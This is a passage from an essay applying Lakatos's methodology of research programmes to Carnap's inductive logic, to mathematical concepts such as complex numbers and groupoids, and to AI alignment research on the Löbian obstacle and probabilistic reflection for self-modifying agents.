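Lakatos also explained why the programme drifted, and Groves reconstructs his explanation. He thought Carnap had wanted axioms known to be true by intuition and a complete language for science, so that inductive logic could determine which theories were rational to believe. But major new theories change what counts as evidence for what. Before Newton, nobody could learn anything about a comet's path from the height of the tide. Afterwards, both were evidence for the same law of gravitation. Someone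 who had fixed the measure m beforehand would have had to revise it. Lakatos concluded that Carnap had given up judging theories and settled for a calculus of coherent beliefs, with no way to determine whether those beliefs were rational. His final verdict, that the historian "may have to record" a degenerating problem-shift, was a little more cautious than his reputation suggests.

### Carnap's side, and what grew from his work

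Carnap never answered the essay in print, but he read an early draft, made several criticisms in a letter, and asked Lakatos to leave it out of the conference proceedings it was written for. According to Groves, that draft didn't yet contain the main argument for degeneration, so nobody knows what Carnap thought of that argument.

Groves defends Carnap by arguing that his aim was always *explication*, which means replacing a vague idea with an exact one that is useful for some purpose. In 1953 Carnap compared himself to Aristotle, who wrote down exact rules for the deductive reasoning people were already doing. On this reading, Carnap thought of axioms as more or less useful, never as true or false, so he can't have abandoned a search for true ones. Groves accepts that Carnap's 1950 book encouraged the misreading. In it, Carnap called his statements about probability "analytic" and "objective",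 and wrote that the economist John Maynard Keynes had meant the same concept, although Keynes believed in real logical relations that people could discover.

This seems a good answer to the charge that Carnap broke a promise, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of degeneration, because Lakatos's test compares problems by how interesting they are, and a programme can keep its aim while working on smaller and smaller parts of it. If the aim was to write down exact rules for reasoning in science and everyday life, reasoning about urns is still a small part of that.

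Groves also argues that the programme was progressive, which requires him to decide what could stand in for new facts. He counts new axioms and richer formal languages as theoretical progress, but a busy, degenerating programme would also produce results like these. He replaces confirmed predictions with a more convincing test, which is whether the formal rules turn out to be useful in science or everyday life. He finds few successes by that standard. Carnap had hoped that statisticians would at least defend their methods against his criticisms, but complained that none did.

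The best evidence of usefulness came later. Groves follows the statistician Sandy Zabell, who argued in 2011 that many popular statistical models amount to Carnapian systems. One example is the symmetric Dirichlet prior, a common starting point for estimating the probabilities of several categories, which leads to the same predictions as the λ formula. With three or more categories and under some mild conditions, that formula follows from one main assumption, Johnson's sufficientness postulate, under which the probability of an outcome on the next trial depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of trials so far. A statistician can now ask whether the assumption is reasonable for the data at hand. It isn't reasonable if a run of dark red balls should make us expect light red ones, because the formula ignores similarity between colours.

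Carnap's share of the credit for this is less clear. The postulate is named after the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, who had reached it earlier, and Carnap's group seems to have repeated some of his work without knowing it. Brian Skyrms found a strand of modern statistics similar in spirit to Carnap's logic but, as Groves notes, did not show any direct influence.

Others continued the mathematics. Since the mid-1980s, logicians in Manchester have extended it to languages that describe relations between objects, which Carnap had planned to study but hardly reached. Jaakko Hintikka and Risto Hilpinen developed systems in which general laws can have positive probability. Kuipers thinks even Carnap's restricted programme was successful, and that Lakatos called it degenerating too early. Carnap's original question has certainly lasted longer than his answer, since people still propose new theories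 of rational belief, including logical induction.

Lakatos's verdict was defensible in 1968, when the urn results had found little use outside the programme, but it is harder to defend now. All such verdicts are provisional. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. In 1987, the discovery of large score gains between generations, which heredity could not explain, reversed the two programmes' positions.

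Another difficulty concerns the hard core, the tenets that members of a programme are supposed never to give up. Stephan Hartmann argues that Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in, is a progressive programme. *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to meet three challenges about evidence, he gives up the standard rule for revising probabilities, which had been a core tenet. Lakatos regarded abandoning the hard core as the worst thing that could happen to a programme, but in this case it looks more like a sensible repair.

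### Research programmes in mathematics

Lakatos hoped to return to mathematics with the ideas he had developed for natural science, as Corfield recalls in *Beyond the Methodology of Mathematical Research Programmes*, a 1998 paper that became a chapter of his 2003 book. Lakatos died in 1974 without doing so, and others had to work out what a mathematical research programme might be.

Michael Hallett's 1979 proposal is the closest to use-novelty in science. For him, a theory makes progress by solving problems that its inventors did not design it to solve.

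Complex numbers show why this is attractive. Sixteenth-century Italian algebraists had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4 it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

which looks meaningless, since no ordinary number has a negative square. But if one calculates with √−1 as though it were a number, the cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and their sum is 4, which does solve the equation. If that were all, complex numbers might be no more than a trick for cubics. In 1896, however, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used functions of complex numbers to prove how the primes thin out among the whole numbers, a problem that had nothing to do with cubics. It is hard to see how a mere trick could have done that.

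Hallett's criterion is too strict as a requirement for progress, though. Turing devised his machines in 1936 to answer David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which formulas of logic are valid, and he proved that none could. Because he designed the machines for that problem, solving it doesn't count in the theory's favour by Hallett's standard, and a judge would have to wait for the machines' later uses. But Turing's answer would have been a major advance even if nobody had found another use for them. The criterion works better as a sign that a theory does more than solve the problem it was designed for.

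In a 1991 book on Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics, Teun Koetsier judged larger and looser units, which he called research traditions. The term comes from the philosopher of science Larry Laudan, who objected that Lakatos treated a programme's hard core as fixed. As Groves reports the objection, this seems to reward dogmatic programmes over flexible ones. Work within a tradition shares broad assumptions about its subject and methods, but these can change over time. A tradition progresses by becoming better at solving problems.

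Such a unit suits mathematics, where standards of proof have themselves changed, but those changes also make a simple tally of solved problems misleading. Eighteenth-century mathematicians calculated freely with divergent series, infinite sums that don't settle on any value. Euler took 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … to equal ½, and his methods often led to correct results. In the 1820s Cauchy denied that such series had sums, and Abel called them an invention of the devil. They gave up a tool that had solved real problems, and mathematicians recovered much of it only late in the century, when they defined exactly what a divergent series could be said to equal. On a tally taken in 1830, the new rigour might well have looked like a loss, though few historians would now call it one. One could give extra weight to problems about rigour, but then most of the judgement would go into choosing the weights.

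### Corfield on hard cores and groupoids

David Corfield's criticism is more fundamental, because he doubts that the important part of a mathematical programme is a set of claims. Lakatos suggested algebraic topology as an example of a mathematical research programme. Algebraic topologists assign algebraic objects to spaces to answer questions about the spaces. An early, simple example is the number V − E + F, which distinguishes a sphere from a surface with a tunnel through it. Corfield's *Kuhn and Modern Mathematics* (2022) presents algebraic topology as a continuation of *Proofs and Refutations*.

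Lakatos took the hard core of algebraic topology to be its formal axioms. Corfield (2002) traces this to an assumption Lakatos never fully abandoned, that the knowledge worth a philosopher's attention consists of theoretical statements. Lakatos thought that hidden lemmas, once found, became axioms that members of the programme had to defend.

The history doesn't fit this well. Poincaré began the subject in the 1890s, but Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod didn't announce axioms for homology, one of its main tools, until 1945. Topologists later dropped one of those axioms on purpose and got a family of useful new theories. If the axioms were the hard core, the programme had no hard core for its first fifty years and later abandoned part of it. The aim of learning about spaces through algebra lasted throughout.

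In a passage that Groves quotes, Corfield says that seventeenth-century mathematicians would have called Euclid's axioms true, whereas a mathematician today, asked whether a system of axioms is true, would more likely answer that it has interesting models or describes an important construction. Corfield therefore wants the hard core to include "higher-level beliefs and aims". This broader notion fits mathematics much better, but it makes verdicts less definite, because an aim is harder to pin down than an axiom and can survive almost any change of theory.

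It also leaves open how to tell whether the aim is worth pursuing. Corfield notes in *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* (2003) that mathematicians promote their research programmes by appealing to an enormous variety of qualities, to which they give different weights. His main case is a dispute over whether groupoids are an important concept or a needless variation on groups.

A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same, in which any two can be combined by doing one after the other. In a groupoid, each operation has a starting point and an end point, and two operations can be combined only if one ends where the other starts. A group is a groupoid with a single point.

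Alan Weinstein's example of a tiled bathroom floor shows why the extra freedom is useful. An infinite tiling would look the same if it were slid along by one tile. A real rectangular floor has edges, so sliding it never works, and it has only four symmetries: leaving it alone, flipping it either way, and turning it halfway round. The group of these symmetries doesn't capture the obvious fact that the tiles in the middle all look alike. A groupoid can, because it can include an operation that goes from a spot on one tile to the matching spot on another without moving the whole floor.

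Sceptics can reply that groupoids contain little that is new, so we might as well just study groups. If the operations connect all the points, the groupoid's structure depends only on the number of points and on the group of operations that start and end at any one point.

One answer comes from algebraic topology. Topologists study the loops that start and end at a chosen point of a space, counting two loops as the same if one can be gradually deformed into the other. These loops form a group, and a standard theorem lets topologists calculate it from the groups of two overlapping parts of the space. But the theorem requires the overlap to be in one piece. Two arcs that cover a circle overlap in two places, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the group of the circle, one of the simplest spaces with a hole in it.

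In 1967 Ronald Brown published a version for groupoids that does apply. It uses one point in each overlap, A and B. Up to deformation, there is one path p from A to B along the upper arc and one path q from A to B along the lower arc, and every path between the chosen points is made of p, q and their reversals. Going out along p and back along q is one trip round the circle, and every loop at A repeats this trip some whole number of times, in one direction or the other. The loops therefore correspond one-to-one with the integers. The final answer is a group, as the sceptic would expect, but the calculation needed two points.

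This is a gain, but Lakatos's categories don't describe it well. The older theorem was true, so Brown faced no counterexample, and nobody had to give up or defend an axiom. He removed a restriction by finding a better concept. Corfield's approach can count this as progress, because he often judges concepts, and credits those that make new calculations possible or connect areas that had seemed separate. Philip Kitcher's account of mathematical progress, which Frigg and colleagues summarise, is compatible with this. Kitcher measures progress from where mathematicians started, not towards a final goal.

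Judging a concept by what it has achieved still depends on somebody having used it. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann published a book that contained much of what is now linear algebra, the study of vectors and spaces of any number of dimensions. Almost every science uses linear algebra today, but hardly anyone read the book at the time. A fair-minded judge in 1860 would have found very few calculations it had made possible or fields it had connected.

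## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

The reservoir program could approve its successor if it could justify the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules out this justification when both programs reason in the same formal theory. Research on this problem, the Löbian obstacle, began around 2012, so judging it now is almost as early as judging Grassmann's book in 1860.

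### Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano arithmetic, or a stronger theory whose axioms a machine can list, and let □φ mean that T proves φ. Löb's proof uses three facts about T:

- *Fact A.* If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, as in Gödel's argument.
- *Fact B.* T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- *Fact C.* T proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is Fact A again, as a theorem of T itself.

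The theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. To prove it, assume that T proves □φ → φ, and use the diagonal construction to find a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the construction.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the left-to-right half of line 1 by Facts A and B.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by Fact B.
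4. □ψ → □φ, because by Fact C □□ψ holds whenever □ψ does.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, from line 5 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
7. □ψ, from line 6 by Fact A.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In that case □φ → φ means that T is consistent, so T can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1.

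### An agent that needs a proof before it acts

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for programs that replace themselves. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the results at a workshop in November 2012, according to the draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

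Suppose the old reservoir program takes an action only after proving in T that the water will stay below the mark if it does. The new program follows the same rule. By reading the new program's code, the old one can prove that, for every action b,

if the new program does b, then □(b is safe).

The agent needs to conclude that b is safe. The missing step is □φ → φ, where φ is "b is safe", and the agent needs it for every b because it can't predict which action the new program will choose. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ for a given b only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved it for every b, T would also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. If T proved □φ → φ for all sentences φ, it would prove 0 = 1.

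The same thing happens with a more cautious design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). The agent has a default action and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. This component can propose another action only with a proof that the action is expected to do at least as well as the default. To approve a new version of itself by the obvious argument, the agent would need a theory that proves every possible action is at least as good as the new default, so the new default would have to be the worst option available.

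People sometimes suggest requiring a proof that every modification is safe. A reply to one critic who suggested this, in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, points out that MIRI started from the same strategy. The critic had assumed that the only drawback was losing some safe modifications that can't be proved safe. The problem is more serious, because the proof fails even for a successor that is essentially the same as the old program.

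The obstacle affects delegation too. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it can't act on the report. It has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows the check will succeed. Its designers could fix this case by letting it act on □φ whenever it may act on φ. That doesn't help with a successor that acts for itself, since the machine would have to approve all the successor's judgements in advance.

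### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest workaround uses a different theory for each generation. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, and T₂ is T₁ plus the corresponding axioms for T₁.

Suppose the first controller reasons in T₂, and engineers offer it a successor that acts only on proofs in T₁. The first controller can prove that whatever T₁ proves is true, so it approves. For the same reason, the second controller later approves a third that uses T₀. But when the engineers offer the third controller a fourth that also uses T₀, the third has no axiom stating that T₀ is reliable, so it must refuse, even if the fourth is identical to it.

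Fallenstein and Soares observe that an agent that starts with T₇ gets seven rewrites. The theories also get weaker as the chain goes on. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, and T₀ cannot, so the second controller can prove something that the third cannot. The third may find proofs much faster, but it has fewer to find. This violates the requirement that the last program in a long chain be as capable as the first.

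### The procrastination paradox

Giving T an axiom of trust in itself produces a contradiction that can affect an agent's decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next moment. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment, and nobody ever presses the button.

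An agent that uses ZFC avoids this. It can't prove that its future self is reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Using infinitely many theories instead of one doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have *only nonstandard models*. Their axioms can be true only of a number system that has extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can prove that the button gets pressed at some moment even though it doesn't get pressed at moment 0, 1 or any other moment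 an agent will reach.

A commenter in the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that this is a real problem, because the agent's argument is an induction with no base case. It has a step from each moment to the next but no moment at which the button gets pressed. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent limits the number of successors, the button will get pressed. This diagnosis is correct, and a deadline does solve the problem for the button. But the self-trusting theory is still unsound because it allows an invalid argument, and the agent's designers would have to notice every goal that needed a deadline.

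### Chains that never run out

The theorem about infinite series assumes that each theory trusts the next about *everything*. In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound theories in which each one trusts the next only about claims of the form "at every time, X holds", where a computer can check whether X holds at any given time. For example, "the water never rises above the mark" is such a claim if a computer could simulate the reservoir, but "the button gets pressed eventually" is not.

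For such claims, knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough. If the theory proved that the water was always below the mark, but the water rose above it at time t, the theory could also prove this failure by simulating the reservoir up to t, and so would contradict itself. Consistency does not rule out false claims that something will *eventually* happen, because no finite calculation exposes them.

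It remains to find an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next consistent. The following trick produces one. Let Con¹ be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Con² the statement that Peano arithmetic plus Con¹ is consistent, and so on. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus one odd axiom:

if x is the smallest code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Conˣ⁻ⁿ.

If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x, so the axiom is true and Tₙ is sound. Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases. If x exists, Tₙ assumes one more level of consistency than Tₙ₊₁ does, which is just enough for the proof. If x doesn't exist, ZFC is consistent and proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ assumes, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each theory is still weaker than the one before it, but because the levels count down from a number that doesn't exist, the sequence never ends, and none of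 the theories is weaker than Peano arithmetic.

Another construction keeps the same theory throughout. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where it refers to code that works in the same way for any type of data. In a simple version, the theory is Peano arithmetic plus a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and, for every formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

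Here □ refers to proofs in this theory itself. The axioms are true when κ is 0, since they then require nothing. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. So, by induction, the axioms are true for every number κ.

Each controller must now prove that its action keeps the water below the mark for the next κ steps. Its successor takes over one step later and proves the same thing from there. The axiom lets the old controller trust that proof for κ − 1 steps, which, together with the step before the handover, covers all κ. The old controller can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, that successor can approve another, and so on.

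An outside observer can conclude that the water is safe forever, because κ could have been any number, but the controller can't. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The method also needs a goal that it can divide into steps, so it doesn't help an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point.

### Acting on something other than truth

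Weaver changes what an agent needs before it may act. He adds the predicate *assertible* for sentences that have a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal theory. One of his axioms is that if φ, then φ is assertible. He omits the converse and uses intuitionistic logic, in which "φ or not φ" isn't automatically true for sentences about assertibility. Without these precautions, a sentence that denied its own assertibility would produce a contradiction.

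Weaver's theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. He then adds a rule that if φ would license an action, so does "φ is assertible", so the machine can now act when the assistant reports a proof, without checking it. Weaver shows that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

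The agent concludes only that the safety of its action is assertible, not that the action is safe, and its designers have decided that this is good enough. That seems reasonable for an assistant. For successors that act, Weaver requires the first agent to prove a statement in which "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the claim of success. Each later agent needs one repetition fewer than the one before, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, but any finite number of them is consistent, so all of them together are. Weaver calls this system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

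*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids Löb's theorem by dropping one of the conditions the theorem requires. Its agents have true knowledge and good evidence for their beliefs, but they don't always know whether they know something. This may well describe people, but the approach doesn't help a program that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic, because Facts A, B and C always hold there.

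In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took a more practical approach and implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them). They had to assume that a certain very large infinite set exists, which makes their theory stronger than the one whose proofs they trust. An agent that replaces itself repeatedly needs a whole hierarchy of such assumptions, so the approach is logically close to the chain of weaker theories. Their work produced a checked implementation of an argument that had existed only on paper. Kumar later worked on safety at DeepMind, where Creighton interviewed him about the wider problem for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019).

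### What a theory can prove about its own consistency

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic and formalises the proof in Peano arithmetic. This seems at first to remove the obstacle altogether, but it doesn't contradict Gödel, because Artemov means something else by a consistency proof.

Gödel's theorem is about a single sentence, which states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. Artemov argues that David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, had in mind an infinite series of statements, "D is free of contradictions", one for each derivation D. A *selector proof* of this series is a procedure that turns any D into a proof that D is free of contradictions, plus a proof that the procedure always works. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) had already argued that Gödel's formula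 distorts the original notion of consistency.

Weaver had pointed out a similar gap between proving that each instance of a claim is provable and proving the general claim. For any number g, if g doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in T, a calculation in T confirms this. If g does code one, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. T can carry out this argument, so T proves that, for every g, the sentence "g doesn't code a proof of a contradiction" is provable in T. But if T is consistent, it can't prove that *no* number codes such a proof.

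Artemov's distinction matters for the history of Hilbert's programme, but it is little help to the reservoir program. According to *Provability of Consistency* (2026), selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, so an agent that acts on theorems gains no new actions. The program has to approve its successor before seeing any of its proofs, but a selector handles derivations only one at a time. Consistency wouldn't always be enough anyway, because a consistent theory can prove false statements, such as that a button will eventually be pressed.

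### Successors that an agent has no wish to change

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. It defines trust by preference: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents in the paper maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. The paper relies on Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

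In updateless decision theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification and do just as well.

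Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, since one big calculation settles everything in advance and no part of the agent has to trust another. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle. An agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. (Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, discuss the same requirement for successors far more intelligent than the agent.)

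The theorem therefore considers an agent that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and pays $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. The agent then has a good reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to assume that such cases don't occur.

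It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent values its own later choice at least as highly as the best option then available. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent be wrong by some amount ε, and finds that modifying itself then looks better by at most ε. The error doesn't grow during the proof, but an error that never shrinks could still give the agent a lasting reason to change itself.

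These theorems allow an unlimited series of decisions without weaker theories or nonstandard numbers, but much of the trust comes from their assumptions. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches. The hard part that remains is how an agent with limited computing power can come to estimate its own future choices well, which is close to the problem the field started with.

### What the theorem refuted, and what people did about it

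The informal conjecture was that a program could use its own reasoning to approve a successor that reasons the same way. Löb's theorem refutes the most natural formal version of this conjecture. It also shows that the step that fails is the inference from "the successor has proved φ" to φ.

The chain of weaker theories is mostly exception-barring. It includes some lemma-incorporation, because Löb's proof uses the same □ throughout and fails if the trusting theory differs from the trusted one. But because the chain requires trust in every kind of claim, it rules out an endless series of reservoir controllers that would have worked, much as a restriction to convex polyhedra rules out the L-shaped block. Fallenstein's sequence is a better response because it restricts the claims, and does so for a reason, since consistency guarantees exactly the kind of claim that a calculation could refute.

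Software engineers distinguish safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). The endless chains recover trust for safety properties but lose it for liveness properties. The original puzzle was about a safety property, so little of its content is lost, though a controller that must *eventually* release water to the farms downstream would need more than these chains provide.

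The hidden lemma, I'd say in Lakatos's terms, is that trusting a reasoner means proving it sound.

The Löbian obstacle rests on the assumption that an agent must prove its successor sound before trusting it. Nobody had stated this assumption, because it hardly looks like one in a theory about proofs. Weaver's agents act on assertibility, and those of Demski and colleagues see no advantage in changing anything. Neither kind proves its successor sound. People mostly don't prove the soundness of what they trust either. An accountant trusts a calculator because it has a good record, without a proof that its circuits are correct.

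Concepts that came out of a proof and were useful later are harder to find. The best candidate is the parameter κ, which makes trust drop by one step at each handover and so avoids the exact match that Löb's proof needs. Weaver's descending constants are similar, and Fallenstein and Kumar adapted the idea for HOL4 under the name "model polymorphism". All of this happened within a few years and among a small circle of people. The Vingean principle has lasted longer, but it was a desideratum from the start. The procrastination paradox, which began as a counterexample and became a standard test, may have been the most useful product of all. Researchers have used versions of it to find faults in two attempts to avoid the obstacle.

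### Agents that nobody would build

A common objection is that the Löbian obstacle concerns agents nobody would build. Engineers don't make programs that act only when they have a formal proof, and the AI systems they train today choose their actions without proving anything. If an agent can trust its successor based on tests and experience, Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares agree that their agents are unrealistic. One of their two reasons for studying them anyway is that formal logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about rivers, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, so a program that needed high confidence in its next version would probably use it. This is plausible for small, critical components, but less so for a successor whose behaviour depends on billions of trained parameters, because nobody knows how to prove much about such a system.

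Their other reason is that similar problems will probably appear even without formal proofs. The procrastination argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and requires only an agent that trusts its future self enough. Christiano and colleagues found some evidence for this when they designed a system that used probabilities in place of proofs, partly to get around the obstacle, and the paradox came back in almost the same form. But that system was also idealised and came from the same research group, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a trained program would put off pressing the button.

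## Probabilities about one's own probabilities: a concept taken from a proof

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz described that probabilistic system in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Löb's theorem stops a theory from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. The four hoped that an agent could at least hold accurate beliefs about the probability it assigns to each sentence. To show this, they had to deal with an older result by Alfred Tarski, which concerns truth rather than proof.

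### Tarski's theorem and the usual ways round it

Tarski wanted to make precise the classical conception of truth, which Tarski, in *Truth and Proof*, illustrates with an explanation of Aristotle's. At the least, calling a sentence true should amount to asserting it, so a truth predicate has to satisfy

True(φ) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. Suppose that arithmetic could define such a predicate for its own sentences. The diagonal construction would then produce a sentence L, the liar, that is equivalent to "L is not true". But by the condition above, L is also equivalent to "L is true". This is a contradiction, so arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and neither can any richer consistent theory.

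MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reproduces part of the draft's introduction, which describes two standard responses. The more popular one is a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate only for the languages below it. This resembles the chain of theories in which each trusts only weaker ones, and it is the same kind of exception-barring. The other response treats sentences like L as neither true nor false, but then the language has no predicate for being undefined, and many harmless statements about its own sentences become undefined too.

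The draft keeps true and false as they are and adds a symbol for probability. *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008) had earlier also tried to get around Tarski's theorem with degrees of belief. It keeps a truth predicate and requires only that a rational person be exactly as confident of "φ is true" as of φ. This is consistent if one gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them holds.

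### The reflection principle

The construction starts with a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and adds a symbol P to its language so that sentences can mention probabilities, including their own. An assignment of numbers to all sentences of this extended language is coherent if it gives 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and if P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains, coherence amounts to spreading a total weight of 1 over the possible models of the language, with P(φ) as the share on models where φ is true. The assignment must also give probability 1 to everything in T.

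So far nothing connects the symbol P with the assignment. A coherent assignment could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to "P(φ) = 0". The probabilistic reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is the assignment itself when it appears outside the quotation marks and the symbol when it appears inside them. If the assignment gives φ probability 0.7, it must give probability 1 to "0.69 < P(φ) < 0.71", and to the same claim with any narrower interval around 0.7. But the principle doesn't require any particular probability for "P(φ) = 0.7".

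This gap is what makes the liar harmless. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

- Suppose that P(G) is below 1/2, say 0.4. By the principle, "0.3 < P(G) < 0.5" has probability 1. That claim implies G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose that P(G) is above 1/2, say 0.6. Then "0.5 < P(G) < 0.7" has probability 1. That claim implies that G is false, so P(G) = 0, another contradiction.

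The same argument rules out every value other than 1/2, so P(G) must be 1/2. This value leads to no contradiction, because every open interval around 1/2 includes numbers on both sides of it. The assignment gives probability 1 to "0.499 < P(G) < 0.501", but that doesn't settle whether P(G) is below 1/2. The statement that P(G) is below 1/2 is G itself, and it has probability 1/2.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the same thing from the point of view of someone considering the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." That person should answer that the probability they assign is almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance that it is slightly lower.

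The principle cannot also require its converse, that P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1 only if P(φ) lies between a and b, without becoming inconsistent. Let S be equivalent to "P(S) < 1". If P(S) were below 1, the principle would give probability 1 to "−1 < P(S) < 1" and therefore to S, a contradiction. So P(S) = 1, which means that "P(S) < 1" is false but, being equivalent to S, has probability 1, and the converse would forbid this.

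If the assignment gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. So the assignment can be wrong about which side of a boundary P(φ) is on, but not by any positive amount. According to the walkthrough, the draft concludes that Tarski's limit comes in a sense from insisting on complete certainty, which leaves no room for even the smallest error. That seems right about why the paradox disappears, but calling the result a definition of truth is generous, since S is false and has probability 1.

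### Kakutani's theorem and the need for open intervals

The draft uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an assignment satisfying the principle exists. The argument about G doesn't show this, because there are infinitely many sentences like G, many of them about one another, and a single assignment has to satisfy the principle for all of them.

A fixed point of a function f is an x for which f(x) = x. If f takes numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1 and has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal of the unit square, and f has a fixed point wherever they meet. Kakutani's theorem covers rules that give each x a *set* of acceptable replies, and it guarantees that some x is an acceptable reply to itself. The x's must form a space that contains all mixtures of its points and is compact, which roughly means that it includes its edges and is bounded. Every x must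 have at least one acceptable reply, and any mixture of two acceptable replies to x must be one too. The graph must also be closed: if a sequence of x's approaches x, and acceptable replies to them approach y, then y must be an acceptable reply to x.

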